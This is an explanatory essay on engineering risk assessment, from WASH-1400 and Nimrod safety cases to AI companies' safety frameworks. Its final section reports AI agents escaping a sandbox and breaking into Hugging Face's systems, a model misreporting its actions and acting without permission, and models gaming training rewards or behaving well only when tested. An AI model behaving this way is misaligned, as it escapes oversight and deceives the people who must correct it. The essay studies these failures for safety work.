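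The team tried to include such connections in the event trees. In one of its simplified examples, a pipe break and four safeguards produced 16 possible sequences. Removing those in which equipment worked without electricity cut the number by about half. The team also used different probabilities for the same equipment on different branches.

One of the real sequences shows why. The team estimated that a station would lose its outside electricity about once in five years. In that event the backup pumps that feed water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, would fail with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The chance that nobody would restore the outside supply within about an hour was 0.2. The frequency of a melted core by this route was therefore

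0.2 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year

With outside electricity available, the same pumps had a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who used that figure would have underestimated the probability of the accident by a factor of almost four.

### What the team found

The team studied two reactors in detail, one at Surry in Virginia and one at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It estimated that each reactor's core would melt, on average, about once in 20,000 years. For the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980, this meant an average of one melted core every 200 years, or a 14 per cent chance of at least one in 30 years.

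Rasmussen had expected a much lower probability. In May 1973, before his team had done much of the fault-tree work, he gave the AEC a rough estimate of one in a million for the chance of a core melting and causing serious health effects. His team found that a core was far more likely to melt than experts had thought, but that most such accidents would do little harm outside the plant.

The team also found that regulators had been focusing on the wrong accidents. At Surry, breaks in large pipes, the classic design-basis accident, contributed about three in a million a year to the frequency of core melt. Breaks between half an inch and two inches across contributed about 20 in a million, because small pipes break more often. Human error was also important, because after a pipe break the operators had to realign valves by hand so that the emergency cooling could reuse the water it had already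 pumped in.

The most useful discovery at Surry concerned two valves that kept high-pressure reactor water out of a low-pressure emergency system. If both failed, the water would burst the emergency system's pipes outside the containment, which would cause a leak, disable the cooling and give radioactive material a way out. The plant could not detect the failure of one valve, so the fault could remain until the second failed. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at four in a million a year and calculated that monthly testing of the valves would cut it about twentyfold. Bell's engineers had reached a similar conclusion about hidden faults in the Minuteman system.

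The numbers were much less certain than these findings. Reactors had not been operating long enough to supply most of the failure rates, so the team also used data from chemical plants and coal- and oil-fired power stations. Many of the rates were given as ranges whose top was 10 or 100 times the bottom. The team used a computer to draw random values from these ranges repeatedly and see how much the final result varied. This method covers errors in the failure rates but not accidents the team had left out, and the team acknowledged that it could not prove it had included everything.

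Its treatment of earthquakes shows how much could depend on judgment. The analysts estimated that a strong earthquake had a one in 1,000 chance of disabling a given safety system, and that two systems generally had to fail before the core melted. The chance of both failing was one in a million if they failed independently, but one in 1,000 if a common cause always made them fail together. The team had no data to choose between these figures, so it took their geometric mean, about three in 100,000, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 either way, which covered the whole range between them.

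Fire was another gap in the study. The team had judged that a fire was unlikely to cause a large release, but in March 1975, between the draft and the final version, a fire burned for seven hours at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The team then calculated the frequency of a core melt from such fires at about one in 100,000 a year, or a fifth of the total from all other causes. It still considered its original judgment sound because the addition was within the study's margin of error. The team left out sabotage because, like Stevens at Sandia, it knew of no convincing way to estimate the probability.

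### The comparison with other hazards

Few people read the technical volumes, but the executive summary was short and reassuring. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles and one in two million for lightning. It put the yearly chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million, about the same as for a meteorite. The comparison followed Starr's recommended approach. According to Wellock, Ramey had added it to the plan for the study because he liked its public relations value.

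The comparison had two serious faults. The first was that it treated figures of very different quality similarly. Tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads every year, so anyone could check the chance of dying in a car. Nobody had ever observed the reactor accidents, so the team had to calculate their probabilities. The summary claimed that these calculated probabilities were right to within a factor of five.

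The second fault was that the main graphs counted only people who would die soon after the accident. A footnote disclosed this and explained that comparable figures for delayed deaths did not exist for other hazards. But cancer was one of the main dangers of a large release. By the study's own figures, an accident with a yearly probability of one in a million at a given reactor would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause about 170 cancers a year, most of them over the next few decades, for a total of several thousand. These people would be harmed even though, as the summary correctly pointed out, the increase would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cases a year that the same population would have anyway.

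The summary also stated that the study did not judge whether the risks were acceptable, and that a broader part of society should decide. A reader who had just seen reactors compared with meteorites could easily have concluded that the question was settled. When Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, presented the first estimates to Congress in 1974, she likened the chance of a major accident to that of being dealt four of a kind at poker twice.

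### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final study in October 1975. In 1977 Representative Morris Udall told the NRC that many people thought the study had given a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study.

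Lewis's group reported in September 1978. It praised the event trees and fault trees, recommended that regulators use them more, and agreed that small leaks and human error deserved more attention. It was much harsher about the results. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the agency's historian, the group called some calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones". It criticised the treatment of weather, evacuation, fires and earthquakes, and noted that the study team had considered only reactors running at full power. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study team had greatly understated their uncertainty.

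In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and warned against using the absolute risk values uncritically. Newspapers reported that the agency had disowned the study. One official recalled a "chilling effect" on staff who might have used the study's methods.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. Faulty maintenance had left the backup pumps unable to take over. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened as designed but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material reached the public.

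The study's supporters could claim that it had pointed to small leaks and operator error, which the design-basis approach had neglected. It had also predicted that most melted cores would do little harm outside the plant. But Bartel notes that the team had not identified the sequence of events at Three Mile Island, where operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. The plant's design also differed from Surry's, so nobody had analysed its particular weaknesses.

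The accident is weak evidence that the study's overall estimate was too low, at least for the reactors of that period, though a single accident cannot establish a rate. By early 1979 American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one melted core in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melted core by then was only about 2 per cent. Official inquiries into the accident nevertheless called for more risk assessment. The studies that followed included earthquakes, fires, floods and reactors running at less than full power.

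### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC had no official answer to Starr's question until 1986, when it adopted two numerical goals after several years of debate. Lochbaum (2000) quotes them in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. The first is that, for an average person living near a nuclear station, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. The second is that the risk of fatal cancer for people near the station should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

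WASH-1400 put the average American's chance of dying in an accident at one in 1,600 a year, so the first goal comes to about one in 1.6 million. Around one American in 500 died of cancer each year in the 1980s, so the second goal comes to about one in 500,000. Both are far stricter than the illustrative figure from Starr's yardstick. Like that yardstick, they start from the risks people already face, but the factor of 1,000 avoids Starr's assumption that people have accepted those risks. A neighbour who thinks the roads are much too dangerous can still agree that a thousandth of the danger from all accidents is small.

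The margin also makes it easier to use an uncertain calculation. WASH-1400 estimated the risk to someone in the general vicinity of a reactor at one in five billion, about 3,000 times below the first goal. People close to the fence would run a higher risk, but even an error of a factor of 100 would probably not have pushed the estimate above the goal.

However, both goals concern the risk to an individual, so they do not depend on how many people live nearby. A station beside a city can meet them as well as one beside a village, although an accident near the city could kill far more people. Farmer's steeper line and Fischhoff's survey had both reflected a special concern about accidents that kill many people at once. The goals also leave out evacuation, the loss of land and the cost of damage. In the largest accident that Rasmussen's team considered, the authorities would have to relocate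 everyone from 290 square miles and the damage would reach $14 billion.

The NRC treated the goals as aims for its own policy. It did not require owners to prove that their reactors met them, and few could have done so. In 1988 it told every owner to look for weaknesses that might lead to a severe accident, and all of them chose to do a probabilistic risk assessment. According to Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, most owners calculated how often the core would be damaged and how the containment might fail, but did not estimate the harm to people. They therefore could not compare their reactors with the goals.

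Lochbaum also doubted the frequencies in the assessments, which assumed that reactors complied with the safety rules, although owners reported more than 1,000 violations a year. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas had the same standard design, but Callaway's owner calculated that some events were 10 to 20 times as likely to damage the core as Wolf Creek's owner did. In Tennessee, one owner found that an accident was 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, a station of the same design, but the ratio fell to two after recalculation. Similar reactors can differ in equipment or operation, but the fall from 13 to two suggests that much of the original difference came from the analysts' assumptions. Lochbaum objected most to the NRC's use of such results to let owners cut back on tests and inspections.

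In 1983, Robert Bernero, an NRC official, argued that nuclear experts had focused so much on whether reactors met a safety goal that they neglected the practical warnings in their risk assessments, including those that anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island.

In 1995 the NRC decided to use probabilistic risk assessment more widely, but as an addition to design-basis accidents and defence in depth. The older methods protect against some accidents that analysts have left out of their trees, because a containment building can limit the release of radioactive material whatever caused the core to melt. But they also have limits, as the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan showed in March 2011. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and the emergency supply took over as planned. Then a tsunami higher than the plant could withstand flooded the site and disabled the emergency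 power, causing three cores to melt.

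## The British safety case and the Nimrod crash

American nuclear regulators listed the accidents that a reactor had to withstand, and the owner had to show that it could. British regulators leave more of the work to the operator, who has to identify the plant's dangers and convince an inspector that they are under control. Engineers call the operator's argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. The practice goes back to a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for bombs, but civil disasters did more to spread it.

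### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

The reactor was one of two at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Fans blew air past uranium fuel in a large block of graphite. Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape suddenly as heat. The operators therefore warmed the graphite from time to time to release the energy gradually. They had no proper manual for this and too few temperature gauges in the hottest part of the reactor. In October 1957 the fuel caught fire during one of these releases. The operators eventually put the fire out with water, knowing the water might cause an explosion. Radioactive iodine drifted over farmland, and the government banned milk from about 200 square miles.

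In 1959 Parliament made it illegal to run a nuclear plant without a licence. The law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the Windscale weapons plant, so the accident there first led to stricter control of civil power stations. According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, another act in 1965 set up a licensing system that required safety cases at every phase.

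Most other British industries still followed detailed rules. Officials usually wrote these after an accident and could not keep them up to date as technology changed. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens to review the system. The resulting Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals and left employers to decide how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, but many companies in dangerous industries used them to show they had complied.

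*Regulatory reform*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, credits two chemical accidents with spreading safety cases beyond nuclear power. An explosion at Flixborough in Lincolnshire killed 28 people in 1974, and a plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. European law then required operators of major chemical sites to report their hazards and how they controlled them.

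The largest change followed the loss of Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 workers started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to demonstrate the safety of their platforms to themselves as well as to the regulator. The government committed to requiring safety cases offshore (Barrell, 1992), and did so in regulations in 1992.

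The Ministry of Defence therefore adopted a method that civil industries had already developed extensively. Its standard for safety management, Def Stan 00-56, was first published in 1991, and in September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. American methods also had some influence. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), which covers an RAF strike aircraft, lists the American standard MIL-STD-882 among its references, along with Def Stan 00-56.

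### Claim, argument and evidence

Def Stan 00-56 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". AI companies now use the term too, but *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that they have substantially changed its meaning.

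The main claim of a safety case has to name the system, its use and its environment. "This aircraft is safe" is too vague to test, because the same type may carry different equipment, refuel in the air or move from cold seas to a hot desert. If its owners want to use it differently, they have to check whether the old argument still applies. Civil aircraft have a more predictable working life, so the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline can each argue for the safety of their own part. The armed forces want one argument for the whole system, and a named officer is responsible for it.

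The argument in a safety case explains why the evidence supports the claim. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, observed that an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. A hazard log under MIL-STD-882 can list every danger and its rating without explaining why the system as a whole is safe enough, which a safety case must do. Analysts usually divide the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly, and many diagram these claims in Goal Structuring Notation.

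For instance, an air force may claim that its crews are competent because they have trained for their tasks, fly often enough to keep their skills, and pass regular assessments. The crews' logbooks support the claim about flying, but only if they are kept up to date, so the Military Aviation Authority also wants evidence that supervisors check them every month. There can be a great deal of evidence, so engineers summarise the case in a report that refers to it.

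### As low as reasonably practicable

British law also requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The usual legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a rockfall killed a miner. An employer can leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

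In simplified form, let *p* be the yearly probability of an accident that a precaution would prevent, *N* the number of people it would kill, *T* the number of years the system will remain in use, and *V* the value placed on preventing one death. The employer must take a precaution that costs *C* unless

*C* > *g* × *p* × *N* × *T* × *V*

where *g* is greater than 1 and stands for the gross disproportion. The judges gave no number for it.

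Suppose that an aircraft with a crew of 12 has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a fatal fire, and that the air force will fly it for another ten years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing the danger is worth £240,000. A £400,000 modification costs less than twice that, so the air force would have to fit it. But if an analyst had put the probability at one in 100,000, the benefit would appear to be only £2,400, and the air force could reasonably refuse. The rule gives little protection against a hazard that someone has wrongly called improbable.

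A risk can be ALARP and still be too high if every remaining precaution is extremely expensive. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires risks to be tolerable as well. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces the British approach to tolerability to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, later suggested that the yearly risk of death should be at most about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

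Stevens had argued at Sandia that a weapon design should get no credit for being safer than its threshold. Under ALARP, by contrast, designers who have met the limit must still make any improvement that is worth its cost, and show that they have looked for such improvements.

### How one objection can defeat a claim

Suppose that an aircraft has a hot-air pipe in the same compartment as its fuel lines. Its designers claim that on patrol flights, fuel will catch fire there no more than once in a million flying hours. They offer two supporting arguments. Leaks are rare, because maintenance records show that fuel gets into the compartment only once in 10,000 flying hours. The pipe is also rarely hot, because the manual says that crews use it only to start the engines. This takes about five minutes of an eight-hour flight, or 1 per cent of the time. If leaked fuel drains away quickly but always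 catches fire when the pipe is hot, the rate of fires is

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per flying hour

and the claim holds.

A mechanic then objects that crews also leave the pipe on during the flight to run the air conditioning. This defeats the argument that the pipe is rarely hot. The manual is good evidence of what the designers intended but not of what crews do, so adding more pages from it will not help. The argument about leaks still holds, but on its own it supports a rate no lower than one fire in 10,000 flying hours, which is 100 times the claimed maximum. The designers can move or insulate the pipe, forbid crews to use it in flight, or ask someone to accept the higher risk.

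### The fire aboard XV230

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft based on the Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people aboard died.

The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the broader causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had touched a duct carrying air at about 400°C, and that three design changes had made this possible. The manufacturer had installed the duct in about 1969. Ten years later it added an air-conditioning unit that drew hot air through the duct in flight, and ten years after that it fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment.

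He thought that the fuel had most likely overflowed from a relief valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage, and seeped in beside the duct. If so, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. In that case, as with the Mars Polar Lander, a calculation based on how often parts fail would have missed the danger.

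The Nimrod fleet had a completed safety case that was supposed to find such hazards. It contained the same error as the example above, stating that the duct was used only during engine start. It also relied on a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist in that part of the aircraft, and on insulation that had gaps and was in poor condition.

The safety case estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. By 2006 the fleet was having about 26 such leaks a year. At the estimated rate, that many leaks would have required 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. If the estimate applied to each coupling separately, and every aircraft had 500 couplings, the fleet would still have needed six aircraft in the air at all times. Asking the mechanics would have revealed the mistake. Crews had also seen fuel overflow during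 refuelling and run back into the fuselage.

### Who wrote, checked and paid for the case

The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Ministry of Defence paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to do the first two phases, so the company was assessing its own designs. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

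Haddon-Cave blamed BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ in his executive summary, which a training company has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both groups. He found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company had deliberately concealed how much was unfinished. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and had not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The project team later rated H73 "tolerable".

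Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that officials had signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write it, and few people there knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

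He also criticised military safety cases in general. Consultants who had sometimes never seen the equipment wrote very long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones, and auditors checked whether the consultants had followed the process rather than whether their conclusions were right. Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A railway inspector told him that having consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". The ministry could have learned this when its work on the Nimrod safety case was beginning.

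Budget cuts made the problem worse. The part of the ministry that maintained its aircraft was reorganising while trying to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. According to Haddon-Cave, safety and airworthiness stopped being the top priority. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, but still nobody examined the danger properly.

The people involved in the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. Yet the fleet had already lost three aircraft, including one that the crew had to ditch because they could not put out a fire.

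Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash. This is plausible, because the RAF already had much of the information it needed. He therefore wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but to write them itself, make them much shorter and involve the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. In a December statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations.

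The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority still uses the term "safety case". Its auditors found that many safety cases still had the fault Haddon-Cave had identified, despite his reforms. They were collections of documents with no clear argument to connect them.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson thinks the problem goes deeper than careless contractors. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines whether regulators should rely on safety cases. She summarised her objections in *NYTimes*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will usually find a way to do so, and a reviewer who starts from the finished argument is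 likely to make the same mistake. Leveson therefore prefers detailed rules based on past experience.

The Nimrod case supports her in part. Analysts accepted an absurdly low leak rate because they already believed the aircraft was safe. But confirmation bias cannot explain why QinetiQ approved reports that nobody there had read, or why BAE Systems hid the number of open hazards. Such failures of diligence and honesty could undermine any system of approval, as Elaine Thomas's false steel tests undermined the Navy's.

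The design faults behind the fire were introduced between 1969 and 1989, before the RAF had a safety case for the Nimrod, so the safety case did not cause the fire. But it gave officials a reason to stop looking for the faults, and Haddon-Cave said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they made people feel secure.

Other engineers disagree about how much of this criticism is justified. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, also consider this bias a credible risk, but they reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers always write the case after finishing the design.

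Leveson had also pointed out that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* singled this out as a bold statement. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any regulator. A fairer test would compare accident rates in the same industry before and after the rules changed, and allow for other improvements made at the same time.

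Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, asked why, if confirmation bias was such a problem, it did not also badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs. Many work for the manufacturer and certify its designs on the regulator's behalf. His question became less reassuring after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor had caused the flight control software to push the nose down. American regulators had certified the aircraft under detailed rules. Bloomfield and Rushby call the case an egregious example of failing to deal with a hazard. The crashes suggest that detailed rules do not protect reviewers from a shared mistake, especially when the design includes something the rules did not anticipate.

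Leveson's alternative works best where a technology changes slowly and has a long accident record. A boiler inspector can rely on records from a century of burst boilers, but the engineers who built the first reactors had no earlier reactor accidents to learn from.

### Recorded objections and stricter inference

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They agree with Leveson that confirmation bias is a main danger, along with complacency, but their approach, Assurance 2.0, would change how engineers write the argument instead of abandoning it.

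Its most direct remedy is the "defeater", a recorded doubt about any part of the argument. The mechanic's remark about the air conditioning would be one. The engineers must either refute each defeater with its own argument or accept it as a remaining risk, and they keep it on file so that later reviewers can see how they dealt with it. They can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it.

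Bloomfield and Rushby also expect each step to be deductive, which means that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The hot pipe example is not deductive, because even if fuel lines seldom leak and the pipe is rarely hot, fuel might come from somewhere else or a different part might ignite it. To make it deductive, the engineers would have to add the claim that fuel can enter the compartment only from its own fuel lines. This claim would have been false on the Nimrod, and air crews who had seen fuel run back along the fuselage could have said so.

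The two authors apply a similar test to evidence, asking how much it should change someone's mind and whether it would be just as likely if the claim were false. One example is the belief that 30 years of flying had shown the Nimrod to be safe from this kind of fire. If the fleet had a 2 per cent chance of such a fire each year, it would still have had a 55 per cent chance of avoiding one for 30 years. Someone who initially thought "no danger" and "2 per cent a year" equally likely should therefore raise their confidence in "no danger" only from 50 to about 65 per cent.

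Their hardest requirement is that the conclusion be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change it. This is stricter than requiring a convincing argument, but it still depends on the imagination of the people who apply it, which was Percy Bridgman's worry about atomic tests. A biased team may sincerely fail to think of an important objection.

Recording objections would not have been enough to save XV230. BAE Systems had already recorded the hot duct as an unresolved hazard, but the project team then closed the hazard by calling the risk tolerable without good reason. Assurance 2.0 would have required the team to write down its reasons, giving a reviewer specific claims to challenge, but it would still have depended on someone reading them.

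Participants in the mailing-list discussion broadly agreed that safety cases need competent reviewers, according to a summary in *NYTimes*, though they disagreed about whether an explicit argument makes bias worse. Some thought that safety cases need especially strong review by people trying to prove them wrong. Kelly had warned that organisations often have someone who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it. The Drell panel had wanted its Red Teams to provide that challenge for nuclear weapons. The Nimrod project team never properly appointed the independent safety adviser that its own plan required.

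## What AI companies mean by their safety terms

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish policies on how they decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. METR, a non-profit that tests such models, put forward the idea in 2023, and a company tried out the first policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies use terms from safety engineering, including "safety", "threshold", "safety case" and "red-teaming", but have only sometimes adopted the engineers' methods along with them.

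### Safety

Engineers use "safety" to mean the prevention of unintended harm. The American weapon laboratories dealt with deliberate misuse separately, under "security" and "use control", but AI companies usually include both unintended harm and deliberate misuse under safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as engineered viruses, harmful manipulation such as interference in an election, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The first three mostly involve someone using a model to do harm on purpose, so only loss of control clearly fits the engineering definition.

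The framework also mainly covers very large harms. Its examples of severe harm are a model helping to kill more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. Under MIL-STD-882E, by comparison, an accident that could kill one person is catastrophic. OpenAI has other policies for smaller harms. When it concludes under this framework that a model's risks are acceptable, it is referring to the risk of disasters, but a customer might take the word "safe" to cover much more.

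OpenAI's list of dangers has changed too. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left persuasion to the company's rules for users and for model behaviour. The 2026 framework includes manipulation, probably because European rules now call for companies to consider it, though OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory.

The British government moved towards the weapon laboratories' usage in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on matters such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than bias or freedom of speech. "Security" is the more exact word for protection against attackers, but it fits the institute's work on loss of control less well, because the danger there may come from a model that nobody meant to be harmful.

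### Thresholds

A risk threshold, such as Walske's limit of one in a million per accident, tells engineers how likely a harm may be. Industrial engineers apply the same idea to protective equipment through IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission first issued in 1998. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, which are bands of failure probability. For equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off valve, the bands are:

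| Level | Probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

An engineer setting a SIL starts from the acceptable frequency of an accident and works back to how reliable the equipment must be. Suppose that the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and that the owner will accept a burst once in 20,000 years. The shut-off system may then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed, so it has to meet SIL 3.

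The standard has other bands, in failures per hour, for equipment that works continuously. It also prescribes how carefully engineers must design and check a system at each level. These requirements matter most for software, which has no failure rate like a relay's. A SIL for software therefore largely reflects how its makers worked, so engineers do not get all their figures by counting failures.

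AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. OpenAI calls the levels in its framework "risk tiers" but defines them by capability. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help a novice (someone with only basic technical training) create a known threat. It reaches the third if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

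To get from such a tier to a risk, an analyst would need several more numbers. In simplified form, the expected number of successful attacks a year is

*n* × *b* × *s*

where *n* is the number of people who try to use the model for an attack, *b* is the probability that they get past its safeguards, and *s* is the probability that someone who does so succeeds. The model's ability affects mainly *s*. In an invented example, 200 people try each year, one in 100 gets past the safeguards, and one in 1,000 of those succeeds. That gives one attack in 500 years. If somebody then publishes a trick that gets half of them through, the figure becomes one in ten years, although the model is in the same tier as before.

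The example also shows why nobody can simply assign a SIL to an AI model's safeguards. A shut-off valve failing in one factory does not cause valves in other factories to fail, but attackers share methods that get past safeguards. So a filter that stopped 999 of the last 1,000 dangerous requests might stop almost none of the next 1,000.

OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and it promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". But its framework gives no probability for those levels, and OpenAI bases its decisions on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

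Capability thresholds still have a good argument in their favour, because a company can test what a model can do before releasing it, whereas nobody has a record of AI disasters from which to calculate a rate. The Reactor Safeguard Committee also had no record of reactor disasters to calculate from when it set its exclusion distance in 1950. OpenAI tends to be cautious when it is unsure, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were in their nitrogen calculations. It treats test results as the minimum a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

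The two kinds of threshold differ most in what happens after a system crosses them. A system above a risk threshold is too dangerous to operate until someone reduces the risk, whereas a company may still release a model above a capability threshold if it has stronger safeguards. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI set two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". At "High", safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and at "Critical" they must also do so during development. The word "sufficiently" implies a risk threshold, because it assumes that some level of remaining risk is acceptable.

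OpenAI first applied the higher threshold on 1 September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* says that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the policy by then, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power it needed.

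A capability threshold can also miss what a model tends to do. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than Astra about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Neither fault is a new ability. An engineer would call the second one a hazard, and OpenAI found it by testing the model's behaviour rather than by comparing the model with a capability tier.

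### OpenAI's safety case for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a statement of 28 September 2026, OpenAI described how it might produce a safety case.

The statement concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards it for success. An incident in July had shown that a model could do harm before release, too early for an argument about the finished product to prevent it. During a test, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from other computers. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

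OpenAI wants a team to complete its argument before it starts or continues a training run. The argument has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

The evidence on alignment comes largely from the training tasks. If a task contains a mistake, a model may learn to earn the reward by cheating, so people and AI agents search the tasks for mistakes. OpenAI also wants teams to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might behave better in tests than elsewhere. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set limits for this and block any run that exceeds them. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders. A model that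 is graded on its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful to a human monitor.

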